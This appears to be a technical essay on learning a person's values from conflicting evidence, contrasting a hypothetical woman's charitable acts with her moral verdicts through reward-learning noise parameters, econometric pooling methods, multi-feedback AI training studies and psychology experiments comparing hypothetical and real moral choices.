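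Letting the program choose which kind of evidence to request is useful because the best choice depends partly on β. In simulations that used the same β for both kinds, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable and less informative when they were not. A careless demonstrator may take any of many uninformative routes, whereas a well-chosen comparison has only two possible answers, both informative. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons can therefore be wrong for an unreliable person.

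### Later estimates of reliability

Since then, researchers have tried to estimate reliability more finely, or without a calibration phase. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) uses comparisons made by paid online workers to estimate a separate β for each worker, together with the value of each item. There is no known reward to check answers against, so a worker counts as reliable to the extent that her answers fit a ranking that also fits the other workers' answers. This is sensible when there are many workers and only a few are careless. In Mira's case there are only two sources, her conduct and her verdicts, and they disagree, so there is no majority to indicate which is more reliable.

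Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. They use a language model to estimate how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a known cognitive bias, and lower β as that likelihood rises. They trained a language model on data in which three comparisons out of four favoured the biased answer. On their larger test, the model gave the right answer about 2 per cent of the time when trained with one fixed β, and 67.6 per cent of the time with the adjusted β. Before this training, it was right 42.4 per cent of the time.

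The gain depended on how well the judging model recognised each bias. Results improved by more than 80 percentage points where it was right more than 85 per cent of the time, but barely improved where it did little better than guess. Horter and colleagues also needed questions with known answers to tune and check the system. Such answers exist for errors of probability, such as thinking that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but not for whether Mira should give away £20. Marking her refusals as biased by temptation would mean assuming H1 in order to test it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, and they defend doing so only for errors that psychologists have documented over many years.

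In simulations by Baur and colleagues, pooling several kinds of feedback made up for an inaccurate β for comparisons but not for demonstrations. They tested this by making the feedback noisier than their program assumed. On two grids, learning from all four kinds of feedback together kept at least 90 per cent of its normal performance when the comparisons were noisier than assumed, but only 38 to 50 per cent when the demonstrations were. All the sources in these simulations reflected the same values.

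### The relative scale parameter

Transport economists faced the same problem decades earlier. They call observed choices "revealed preferences" and answers to hypothetical questions "stated preferences". These resemble conduct and verdicts, except that a traveller who says which train she would take is predicting her own conduct, not judging what is right.

Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa set out a way to pool evidence of what people do with what they say they intend to do in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), a study of how commuters choose their means of transport. They conclude that stated intentions help to predict behaviour if the analyst corrects for the biases and errors in them. Hensher, Rose and Greene note in *Combining RP and SP data* (2007) that some adjustment of this kind had become popular practice by then.

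The method weights each option by exp(V) in actual choices and by exp(μV) in stated choices, where V is the option's value. The relative scale parameter μ (mu) is the β of the stated choices divided by the β of the actual ones, so it lies between 0 and 1 if statements are noisier than acts, and above 1 if they are less noisy. The analyst then looks for the values and the μ that make both sets of data together most probable.

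The method can tell noise from values because it assumes that people make the same trade-offs in both settings. The amount someone would pay to save an hour is the ratio of the time coefficient to the money coefficient, and noise cancels out of a ratio. If the trade-offs match, every coefficient from the stated data should be the same multiple, μ, of its counterpart in the actual data. Bradley and Daly, in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, specify that the sources must have at least two coefficients in common. With only one, the analyst could attribute any difference in its size to noise.

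Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada applied the method in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* for a railway considering more trains with high-grade carriages. Only four of its 26 daily trains had these carriages, and those four were always full, so past journeys could not show how many people additional ones would attract. The researchers asked travellers to rank rail, bus and car under several imagined timetables. They estimated μ at 1.33, which was not significantly different from 1, so the rankings were about as noisy as the journeys.

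The two sources were less alike in their trade-offs. Business travellers' journeys implied that they valued an hour at about 1,500 yen, their answers implied about 400, and the pooled estimate was 560. The separate figures were imprecise, so the gap may be chance, but pooling would have produced a single number either way. (Statistical tests of whether two sources share one set of values are a separate step.)

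A single source may also have more than one noise level. Bradley and Daly examined how about 300 Stockholm bus commuters ranked cards describing possible services. By the eighth place, β had fallen to about a fifth or a quarter of its value for the choice of the best card. Dutch rail travellers who answered a long series of paired questions also became less consistent as they went on. Assuming one noise level for the whole Stockholm ranking affected the inferred values as well as the confidence in them. Under that assumption, having to change buses appeared to matter about as much to the commuters as a 20 per cent cut in travel time, but with a separate level for each rank, it appeared to matter 2.3 times as much.

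This method does not suit Mira's record because it needs two coefficients and her record contains only one, the difference in value between giving and keeping. That difference is also −0.85 when estimated from her acts and +2.2 when estimated from her verdicts, so μ would have to be negative, which is impossible for a ratio of noise levels. An economist would probably add a separate constant to the stated data to absorb whatever makes people say "giving". Morikawa and colleagues estimated such constants, and for forecasting they kept the ones from actual journeys because they wanted to predict behaviour. That was reasonable for a railway, but doing the same for Mira would decide in favour of her conduct before anyone had examined its conflict with her verdicts.

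### Matched and unmatched data

Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, drop the assumption of shared trade-offs and use people's answers to sort them into types. Someone who reports a 90 per cent chance of taking a job whatever the wage differs from someone who reports 90 per cent only when the wage is high, even if both exaggerate. The answers need only depend on the same hidden traits that drive people's decisions, and differ between people with different traits.

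Suppose a researcher wants to know how poor health affects whether people work. People in poor health may also differ in how much they like working, which would distort a simple comparison with healthy people. If the data are matched, so that the survey answers and later decisions come from the same people, the researcher can compare healthy and unhealthy people who gave the same answers, then average the differences over the answers in the whole population. With unmatched data, which come from separate surveys of different people, the researcher can't tell which answers go with which decisions, and can only compute the highest and lowest effects that some pairing of the two surveys would allow.

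Méango and colleagues tried this on an American survey of people nearing retirement. Respondents' own predictions implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual decisions two years later implied a smaller effect, and the combined estimate was close to the one from decisions alone.

The method's weak point for moral verdicts is its requirement that people with different preferences answer differently. Méango and colleagues say that this requirement would not be met if social pressure led someone with little taste for work to answer like someone who enjoys it. Praise for charity puts the same kind of pressure on people who would rather keep their money. The method also estimates only what people would do, not whether it would be right by their own values.

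### Calibration without known values

Ghosal and colleagues concede that their calibration assumes researchers can "incept" a reward function into a person's head. This is easy with coloured squares, because people will pursue whatever points the table assigns, but nobody can temporarily give Mira a different set of moral values. If a researcher gave her tokens and a rule that donated tokens score double, her choices would show how carefully she reads rules, not how well she resists keeping her own £20, and asking her to answer as a devoted philanthropist would measure how well she understands philanthropists.

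A more promising idea is to calibrate on moral questions that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether to return a lost wallet. If Mira says that one should return it and then does so nine times in ten, perhaps her acts are reliable in general. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves something similar for its own model, in which comparisons alone cannot separate an answer's value from the noise around it, but two fixed reference points can. To fix such points for Mira, the researcher would need to know that she herself values returning wallets, and how much. The researcher would also have to assume that her reliability with wallets carries over to charity. It may not, since returning a wallet doesn't require her to give up anything of her own.

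Without an outside standard, only the product of β and the difference in reward affects the probabilities. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives the intuition that a highly rational player with little at stake looks the same as an erratic one with a lot at stake. Mira's hypotheses avoid this problem only because they fix the difference at one unit by assumption. Her β then combines how much she cares with how reliably she acts on it, and the data show only how consistently she picks one option.

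People can answer consistently for reasons other than their values. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds a "default" to the formula, a pull towards one answer that is unrelated to reward, and proves that comparisons alone cannot separate it from reward and attention. Mira's nine answers out of ten fit H1 with a β of 2.2 and no default, but they fit H2 equally well with a β of 1 and a default of 3.2 units towards the respectable answer.

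### Fitting β to Mira's record

Even without calibration, we can fit a β to each source by finding the values that best fit the data under each hypothesis. The table gives the results, with β restricted to zero or above. (A negative β, which means choices worse than chance, would let both hypotheses fit equally well.) The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the likelihood, so numbers closer to zero mean a better fit. Adding the log-likelihoods of the two sources assumes that their errors are independent.

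| | H1: giving is better | H2: keeping is better |
|---|---|---|
| Best β for her acts | 0 | 0.85 |
| Log-likelihood of her acts | −6.93 | −6.11 |
| Best β for her verdicts | 2.20 | 0 |
| Log-likelihood of her verdicts | −3.25 | −6.93 |
| Total log-likelihood | −10.18 | −13.04 |

The totals differ by 2.86, so the record is about 17 times as probable under H1 as under H2. This ratio compares best fits, whereas a full posterior would average over the possible values of β. Still, it looks like a fairly strong result in favour of giving.

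Under each hypothesis, the best fit sets β to zero for the source that contradicts it, which treats that source as a series of coin tosses. That source is Mira's acts under H1 and her verdicts under H2. A fair coin would give seven refusals in ten fairly often, but would rarely give nine identical answers in ten. Fitting β under H1 therefore makes her verdicts 40 times as probable as coin tosses would, while fitting it under H2 makes her acts only 2.3 times as probable. Dividing 40 by 2.3 gives the factor of 17 in favor of H1.

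The calculation favours H1 only because Mira's verdicts are steadier than her acts. If she had kept her money nine times in ten and said "giving" seven times in ten, it would favour keeping by 17 to 1. If she had been equally steady in both, it would favour neither. If she had said "giving" all ten times, whether from conviction or because she was reciting a slogan, the ratio would have been about 450 to 1 for giving. The calculation would therefore recognise that a miser with fixed habits and vague opinions values his money, but it would also mistake a hypocrite with a well-rehearsed speech for a generous person.

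### Erring low when two sources conflict

The advice to err on the low side does not help either. It was sound for a single source because a lower β meant less confidence in the conclusions drawn from that source. When two sources disagree, lowering one β gives the other source more relative weight. The next table uses a β set by hand and kept the same under both hypotheses.

| β for acts | β for verdicts | What Mira's record favours |
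|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Giving, by 55 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | Keeping, by 7 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | Giving, by about 1,100 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | Giving, by 2.7 to 1 |

Two analysts can both follow the advice to be cautious and still disagree about Mira. One who is cautious about what people say will conclude that she prefers to keep her money, while one who is cautious about what people do under temptation will conclude, with great confidence, that she prefers to give it. Lowering both β values by the same factor reduces confidence but doesn't change which preference the evidence favours, because that depends on the ratio between them. On this record, the evidence favours keeping whenever the β for acts is more than twice the β for verdicts.

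## Combining the evidence and computing the result

The odds in the last table came from multiplying the probabilities of all Mira's acts and answers. This relies on an assumption about her errors, and a different assumption can reverse the result.

### The product rule

Take one act, a, and one verdict, v. For any reward function r,

P(a, v | r) = P(a | r) × P(v | a, r)

The last term is the probability of the verdict given both the reward function and the act. Conditional independence means that once we know r, the act tells us nothing more about the verdict, so P(v | a, r) is the same as P(v | r). The formula then becomes a simple product, and the same reasoning extends to any number of acts and verdicts:

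P(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × P(c₂ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

Jeon and colleagues combine feedback in this way. Each factor is the choice formula with its own β, choice set and grounding.

The assumption allows acts and verdicts to be related. If Mira values giving, she will tend both to give and to speak well of giving, so a stranger could use one to predict the other. It rules out any other link between them. Suppose Mira hears a false rumour that the charity is a fraud, so she keeps her £20 and says that keeping it is better. Or suppose she keeps the money on impulse and then defends keeping it because she has just done so. In both cases the product counts a single error twice.

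### Mira's log-odds

Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying a long list of probabilities. The log-odds of H1 are the natural logarithm of the ratio of H1's probability to H2's, so zero means the two are equally probable.

Since one gift multiplies the odds of H1 against H2 by e^β, it adds β to the log-odds, and each refusal subtracts β. Three gifts and seven refusals come to −4β for conduct. Nine answers of "giving" and one of "keeping" come to +8β for verdicts. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable,

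log-odds of H1 = −4β(conduct) + 8β(verdict)

| β for acts | β for verdicts | Log-odds of H1 | Probability of H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +4 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −4 | 0.02 |

The record is the same in every row, so the β values alone reverse the result. The prior matters much less here. A prior of one in five that a person values giving would subtract 1.4 from the log-odds, lowering the first probability from 0.98 to 0.93.

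With β fixed, the result depends only on the difference between the two counts. A record of 103 gifts and 107 refusals also gives −4β, although most people would conclude from it that Mira hardly cares either way. The calculation cannot show this because neither hypothesis allows for indifference.

### A hundred acts

Records of conduct are often much longer than records of opinion. A bank can list ten years of donations, but few people have answered the same moral question more than a handful of times. Suppose the analyst finds a hundred occasions on which Mira could have given, and she gave at the same rate as before, 30 times. Then

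log-odds of H1 = −40β(conduct) + 8β(verdict)

If both β values are 1, the log-odds that Mira values giving are −32, which is a probability of about one in 80 trillion. The odds would be even only if the β for her verdicts were five times the β for her acts.

If the hundred occasions were separate tests of her values, they should count for more than ten. But the number of occasions depends partly on how the analyst divides up her conduct. A monthly payment to a charity could count as one decision or as twelve gifts a year. If Mira walks past a collection box on her way to work 200 times a year, she may be refusing to give each time, or she may have stopped noticing the box.

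Repetition also averages out only random errors. If temptation pulls Mira towards keeping her money every time, the hundredth refusal is as biased as the first, yet the product rule counts it as new evidence.

### Shared errors

Her verdicts have the same problem. If Mira gave all ten answers in one interview, a wish to impress the interviewer could have affected every one of them. Suppose that, once her values are fixed, any two of her answers have a correlation of 0.5. (Agreement alone does not show this, since ten honest answers would mostly agree too.)

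A standard correction for the precision of an average treats n measurements that all have correlation ρ with one another as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent measurements. Ten verdicts with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Reducing the weight of her verdicts in the same proportion lowers their contribution from 8 to about 1.5. With both β values at 1, the log-odds become −2.5, and the probability of H1 falls from 0.98 to about 0.07. Asking more questions in the same interview would hardly help, because at this correlation even a thousand answers count as fewer than two independent ones.

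This correction is rough because it is a formula for averages, and a correlation does not determine the probability of a particular set of answers. Two models of Mira's interview, both with a correlation of 0.5, show how much this matters.

In one kind of model, her chance of misreporting her values varies between interviews, perhaps with how much she likes the interviewer, but stays the same throughout each interview. The beta-binomial, a common model of this kind, gives H1 a probability of about 0.05, close to the rough figure.

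In the other, she recites one stock answer throughout half of her interviews and considers each question afresh in the rest. If she had been reciting "giving", she would never have said "keeping". Her one "keeping" shows that she was thinking in this interview, so all ten answers count in full and the probability of H1 is again 0.98. The analyst therefore needs to know how her errors are connected as well as how strongly.

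Acts can share errors too. Applying the rough correction to both sources, with a correlation of 0.5, gives H1 a probability of 0.67. Using a hundred acts instead of ten only changes it to 0.66, because a hundred acts with that correlation also count as about two independent acts. The very large odds from the longer record depended almost entirely on treating each refusal as independent.

### Combining evidence by elimination

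Jeon and colleagues work through an example in which a designer teaches a robot arm to balance efficient movement against keeping its distance from a person and a table. They start with 1,371 candidate reward functions. The designer first writes an objective that works well in two practice settings. This eliminates many candidates, but some that remain would bring the arm too close to the person in new settings. The designer then improves one of the robot's paths and compares two others. The remaining candidates all produce the right movement in both practice settings and two new ones.

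The example assumes that all feedback is free of error, which corresponds to setting β to infinity in the choice formula. Combining the evidence then means discarding every reward function that conflicts with any of it. This works when the evidence is consistent, but it would leave no reward function for Mira's record, because her first gift eliminates H2 and her first refusal eliminates H1.

### Averaging separate models

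Another approach is to learn a reward function from each source separately and average the results. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description scores a whole group of similar situations, so it is the closest of the six to a moral principle.

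Metz and colleagues used ten simulated tasks, including walking, swimming, moving an object with a robot arm and driving on a motorway. For each task and each kind of feedback, they trained a reward model on about 10,000 examples. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally gave the best results, and descriptions also held up well when noise was added. But a computer produced the descriptions by averaging the true rewards within each group of similar situations. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect from people, who can't look up the average value of a kind of situation.

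They combined the six models in two ways, by simple averaging and by giving more weight to the more certain models. On a task with a simulated running animal, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback, but on a two-legged walking task it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. In earlier trials on the running task, every pair of feedback types that left out corrections beat both of its members, while mixtures that included corrections, the weakest kind there, did less well.

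A simple average of reward functions, unlike a product of likelihoods, ignores how much evidence supports each estimate. We can see the difference in Mira's record if we estimate the gap in value between giving and keeping instead of fixing it at one unit. With β at 1, the estimate is −0.85 from her acts and +2.2 from her verdicts, which average to about 0.7. The product rule effectively pools her choices, and because twelve of the twenty favour giving, its best estimate is 0.4. With a hundred acts at the same rate of giving, the average would still be 0.7, but the pooled estimate would be −0.6. A simple average therefore keeps the longer record from dominating the shorter one, even when the longer record deserves more weight.

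Separately trained models may also use different scales, since doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In their earlier trials, Metz and colleagues rescaled the models before averaging them, although nobody knows the true conversion between the scales.

### Learning one reward function jointly

Baur and colleagues avoid the problem of scales by training a single reward function on all the feedback at once. Their method, MAVRL, has a likelihood for each of four kinds of feedback.

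| Feedback | What determines its probability |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The difference in total reward between two clips, as in the choice formula |
| Demonstration | At each step, the reward expected to follow from the chosen action compared with the other actions |
| Rating | Where the clip's reward, plus some noise, falls among a series of cut-off points between grades |
| Stop | How much reward the behaviour has lost so far compared with the best alternative, with recent mistakes counting more |

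The product rule requires only a probability for each piece of evidence under each reward function. It can therefore include the likelihoods for ratings and stops, which do not describe the person as choosing from a set of options by the usual formula. An analyst could also include a model of regret or blame, if someone could write one down.

Computing the exact posterior would require a calculation over every possible reward function, which is feasible only in small problems. MAVRL instead trains a neural network to estimate a reward and a margin of uncertainty for each situation and action. Training makes the observed feedback as probable as possible while keeping the estimates close to the prior. On the grid tasks, MAVRL took about five seconds and performed as well as or better than a standard method that approximates the posterior by drawing many samples, which took about 155 seconds.

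Baur and colleagues' method has no separate set of weights for the sources, and they say it removes the need to set the relative weights by hand. But someone still has to choose or estimate how noisy each source is, and in Mira's case the result depends entirely on those numbers. Their printed formula also uses the average log-likelihood of each kind of feedback, whereas the product rule uses the total. For Mira, the average would give −0.4β for conduct no matter how many times she refused. Averaging limits the effect of a long record, but it is also a decision about how to weight the sources.

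They tested the method on three grids and three control tasks. For four of these six, the next table compares it with averaging separately trained models. The scores use the same scale as before, from 0 (random) to 100.

| Task | Averaging separate models | Learning jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with sparse rewards | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a cliff | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 47.3 | 95.3 |
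| Landing a spacecraft | 59.9 | 93.5 |

Joint learning was clearly better on three of the four tasks, but adding more kinds of feedback did not always help. On the landing task, learning from demonstrations alone scored 115.7, higher than both the full mixture and behaviour trained on the true reward.

These scores measure how well a machine behaves, not how accurately it has learned what someone values. On the grid with a cliff, joint learning earned a perfect score even though its inferred reward function was at a distance of 0.481 from the true one, where 0 would mean that the two were equivalent. Metz and colleagues likewise found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the resulting behaviour performed.

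#### Corrupted feedback

Baur and colleagues corrupted ratings and stops as well as comparisons and demonstrations. For stops, they changed how readily the simulated person intervened. The joint model coped with corrupted ratings or stops at least as well as with noisy comparisons, and kept at least 90 per cent of its normal performance on all three grids. Models trained on a single kind of feedback often did far worse. On the grid with sparse rewards, one trained only on demonstrations kept 10 per cent of its performance when these were corrupted.

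Noisy demonstrations remained the joint model's weak point. With them, it kept 77 per cent of its performance on the grid with a trap, but half or less on the other two grids. Corrupting all four kinds of evidence at once did little further damage on those two. These figures are imprecise because each came from only ten runs.

A likely reason is that the model had only one demonstration on each grid, but 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. Errors in many comparisons partly cancel out, but there was no second demonstration to offset the errors in the first. The model also assumed a β of 10 for demonstrations when the true value was 0.1. At a β of 10, an action one unit worse shifts the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

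#### One true reward

Because all the feedback came from one true reward function, the corruption tests show only that joint learning can correct for noise in one source when the others are sound. They don't show how it would perform if conduct and verdicts expressed different values.

Correcting for noise could even be harmful in that case. If three sources agree and the fourth does not, a joint model will largely overrule the fourth, whether its disagreement comes from error or from a value that the other three fail to reflect. A more relevant experiment would generate demonstrations from one reward function and ratings from another, then check whether the model noticed. (Detecting such conflicts requires additional tests.)

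### Choosing what to ask for next

So far the analyst has taken the evidence as given. Often he can also choose what to collect, by asking Mira another question or by watching what she does at the next collection. The usual method is to choose whatever has the highest expected information gain, meaning the amount by which it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward function:

expected gain = Σ P(c) × Σ P(H | c) × log₂(P(H | c) / P(H))

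The first sum runs over the possible responses c, and the second over the hypotheses H. The result is in bits. One bit is the information gained by learning for certain which of two equally probable hypotheses is true. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that a single comparison can never provide more than one bit, so it matters to choose comparisons well. It also reports that selecting questions by information gain helps produce questions that people find easier to answer. This makes sense because when someone has to guess, her answer reveals little about her values.

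Suppose H1 and H2 are equally probable. A response from Mira is then expected to provide 0.04 bits of information if β is 0.5, 0.16 bits if β is 1, and 0.47 bits if β is 2. If β is 1 for her acts and 0.5 for her verdicts, observing one act is therefore nearly four times as informative as asking one question. But a question takes a few seconds, whereas an act requires a real collection and £20 of Mira's own money. Jeon and colleagues point out that the calculation can easily include such demands on time and money.

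In their own experiments on simulated grids, demonstrations were the best feedback to request at first, when the program knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. They assumed that both kinds were free of error. Ghosal and colleagues did not, and their results favoured comparisons for unreliable people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that reliability may change during a session as people tire, so the best kind of feedback to request may also change.

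Choosing evidence in this way can reinforce a mistake, because the analyst computes the expected gain from the same β values he uses to interpret the evidence. If he assumes a β of 2 for verdicts and 0.5 for acts, he will expect more than ten times as much information from a question as from an act, and he will keep asking questions unless acts are much easier to observe. His initial trust in what Mira says then affects both which evidence he collects and how he interprets it, and he may never observe the conduct that could have changed his mind.

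Overconfidence can also lead the analyst to stop asking questions too early. Once the probability of H1 reaches 0.98, only 0.13 bits of uncertainty remain, and another question may not seem worth asking. If ten correlated verdicts produced that figure, the analyst would stop even though the probability after the rough correction is 0.07.

### Meta-choice

Jeon and colleagues consider conditional independence reasonable when a researcher decides what kind of feedback to collect, for example by asking first for demonstrations and later for comparisons. They say it no longer holds when people can choose between several kinds of feedback, because that choice, which they call "meta-choice", is itself informative. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have corrected its path also shows that she thought switching it off was better.

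They model it in two stages. The person first chooses a kind of feedback and then what to express with it. Under a given reward function, the probability that she chooses kind i is proportional to

exp(β₀ × average reward of the behaviour that would result from using kind i)

Here β₀ measures how reliably she picks the better kind of feedback. Multiplying this probability by the probability of her specific correction or other response gives the probability of the whole act.

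Researchers tested the model on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The person could correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so the best choice was to switch the robot off. A robot that took into account that the person could have corrected it instead became more confident that lava was bad. In the other layout, a correction was better, and the person's decision not to switch the robot off showed that reaching the goal mattered. This extra information improved the robot's later behaviour, especially when the person chose well between the two kinds of feedback.

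Assuming that a person's choice of feedback type is meaningful can also lead a robot to badly wrong conclusions, as happened when a simulated person chose at random. When her choices were at least moderately reliable, misjudging how reliable they were mattered much less. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption for people who seem to choose poorly between kinds of feedback.

Mira's record contains no meta-choice, because other people decided when to offer her a chance to give and when to ask for her opinion. But suppose a collection plate comes round and she can either put in £20 or pass it on with a remark. She passes it on and says, "Giving is better." Under H1, speaking is worth one unit less to her than giving, so with β₀ at 1 she speaks 27 per cent of the time. Under H2, she speaks 73 per cent of the time. Given that she speaks, and with β for verdicts at 1, she says "giving"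 73 per cent of the time under H1 and 27 per cent under H2. The probability that she speaks and says "giving" is therefore about 0.20 under either hypothesis. An analyst who counted only her words would take the remark as evidence that she values giving, but her decision to speak rather than give cancels that evidence exactly.

The analyst must not also list this occasion among her refusals, because that would count it twice. He also needs to know what she expected her remark to achieve. If she thought it would persuade the rest of the table to give £100, speaking may have served her values better than putting in £20 herself, and her choice to speak would then be evidence for H1.

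## How far moral conduct and moral verdicts diverge

Mira and the gap between her three gifts and her nine answers in favour of giving are invented, but psychologists have measured gaps of this kind in real people. They have made three different comparisons, which readers often confuse.

- **A verdict against an act.** Mira says that one ought to give, and then either gives or keeps her money.
- **A prediction against an act.** She says that she will give at next month's collection, and then does or doesn't.
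- **A hypothetical choice against a real one.** She says what she would do if someone offered her the chance, while other people get a real offer.

Only a comparison of a person's verdicts with her acts bears directly on how much weight her endorsement deserves. Someone who says "I'd probably keep it, and I'd be ashamed of myself" predicts one act but endorses another. An analyst who mistook her prediction for a verdict would wrongly conclude that she approves of keeping it.

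People answer differently when asked what they would do than when asked what is acceptable. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (2013), 240 people considered 24 dilemmas and answered either "Is it acceptable to…" or "Would you do…". Their closeness to the potential victim affected what they said they would do more than what they judged acceptable.

### Imagined choices and real ones

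*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) found a very large gap between hypothetical and real choices. Each participant in the real version received a £20 note. In each of 20 rounds, they could pay up to £1 of it to weaken a painful electric shock to someone they had just met, and paying the full £1 cancelled the shock. At the end, a random draw multiplied whatever was left by up to ten. The victim was working with the researchers, and participants watched recordings. The researchers excluded four people who doubted the set-up. The remaining 20 kept £12.52 on average, and every one kept something. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the situation, said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7 per cent said they would keep anything.

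Besides having no real money at stake, the readers answered one question about the whole sum, while the other group made 20 small decisions. FeldmanHall and colleagues therefore tested versions in between. In the fullest, 15 people met the victim, felt a sample shock and went through all 20 rounds, knowing that the money and shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people with real money (p = 0.91 for the difference). A comparison of groups this small could miss a difference of a few pounds, but most of the original gap seems to have arisen because the short description conveyed so little. In the terms of the choice model, the readers' answers stood for a vaguer course of events than the other group faced, so the grounding was wrong.

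In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) adapted the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. They showed 192 students two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After 20 seconds, a painful shock would go to the five mice unless the student pressed a button to send it to the one. The button was pressed by 84 per cent of these students, while 66 per cent of 83 others who read about the same situation said they would press it.

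No mouse received a shock, and the students reported having been, on average, 55 per cent sure that none would. Bostyn and colleagues got the same results when they excluded the most sceptical students, and most students said they had felt very uncomfortable.

An experiment with children's meals produced a gap in the opposite direction. In *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014) let participants click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage lost a meal instead of five children. When the choice was real, 80 per cent of British and 49 per cent of Chinese participants clicked. When it was hypothetical, 91 and 73 per cent said they would. The figures come from the same researchers' commentary on the mouse experiment, *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*.

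In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets reply that the two situations are hardly alike. The meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children benefited no matter what anyone did. The children were also on another continent, while the mice were in the room.

Hypothetical answers can still help tell people apart when average answers differ from average conduct. If everyone kept exactly £11 more than they had said they would, their answers would still rank them perfectly by generosity. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested this kind of prediction with 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. This time the trolley threatened other participants' $1 bonuses, and a random draw made some of the decisions count. The old answers were a statistically significant predictor of the new choices, as Dickinson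 had hypothesised in a preregistered plan. But the person deciding always kept their own bonus, so the task measured how people trade off losses to others, whereas Mira is deciding about her own £20.

### Predicted acts and real ones

Most people think they are more generous than their peers. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether this is because people misjudge themselves or because they misjudge others. In one of their studies, students predicted whether they and their peers would buy flowers at a daffodil sale for charity. A news column that quotes Dunning, *science behind holier than thou* (2010), says that about 250 students made their predictions about a month before the sale. According to the magazine The Psychologist, 83 per cent expected to buy flowers, they thought 56 per cent of their peers would, and 43 per cent did. The students therefore predicted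 their peers' behaviour much more accurately than their own.

People can still mispredict how others will act. FeldmanHall and colleagues described their shock experiment to 88 people and asked whether participants would inflict more harm or less when the stakes were real. Most of them (74 per cent) predicted less, but participants inflicted more.

People can also underestimate how morally they will act. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave students 15 tedious sums and offered $5 for ten or more correct answers. They told the students that a "glitch" made the space bar reveal each answer, and the students believed that nobody could tell if they pressed it. Students who took the test cheated on an average of 0.96 problems. Other students, who saw the same sums and said for each whether they would look at the answer, predicted an average of 4.82.

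A pilot study had found a gap of similar size when people made a single overall prediction. *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts*, a follow-up by an overlapping team (Teper, Tullett and colleagues), found the effect again.

Teper and colleagues think that people fail to foresee how strongly they will feel when actually tempted. In the 2011 experiment, sensors on the chest and palms showed more arousal in students who could cheat than in those who were only predicting what they would do. Some of that arousal may have come from the arithmetic, which the predictors didn't have to do. A control group that took the test with no chance to cheat did not differ significantly from the students who could cheat on skin conductance, though it did on two measures of heart activity. The theory at least allows for gaps in both directions, since fear of doing wrong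 can restrain someone in one situation and excitement about a reward can tempt her in another.

### Verdicts and acts

None of the gaps described so far is between what people do and what they judge to be right. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked their readers what they would do with the money. If asked, all 26 might have said that keeping it was wrong, and so might the 20 who kept it. Colman and colleagues criticize the mouse experiment on similar grounds, because its designers never asked anyone whether redirecting the shock was morally appropriate.

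A week or two before the real test, the students had rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one to save many in ten other dilemmas. These verdicts did not significantly predict who pressed the button. The odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no relationship, was 1.35 (p = 0.41). Among the students who only imagined the mice, the verdicts did significantly predict the choice, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (p = 0.03).

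Verdicts significantly predicted imagined acts but not real ones, which does not establish that they predict the two differently. Evans and Brandt (2019) tested that difference directly and found it was not significant, though Bostyn and Roets concede that the study was far too small for the test. The real choices also varied little, because only about 30 of the 192 students did not press the button. The verdicts did predict how students felt about the real decision, as those who had approved more strongly of sacrificing one for many reported less doubt and less discomfort.

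A larger experiment has since found a connection with conduct too. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a recent preprint, describes two studies in which 794 participants could either let two people receive real electric shocks or shock a third person instead. Their answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately" predicted what they did. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, his own account of the research, calls the connection "only very modest". He says one of the earlier questions was whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten, which asks for a verdict. But he also describes the answers as, in a sense, predictions of the participants' own conduct.

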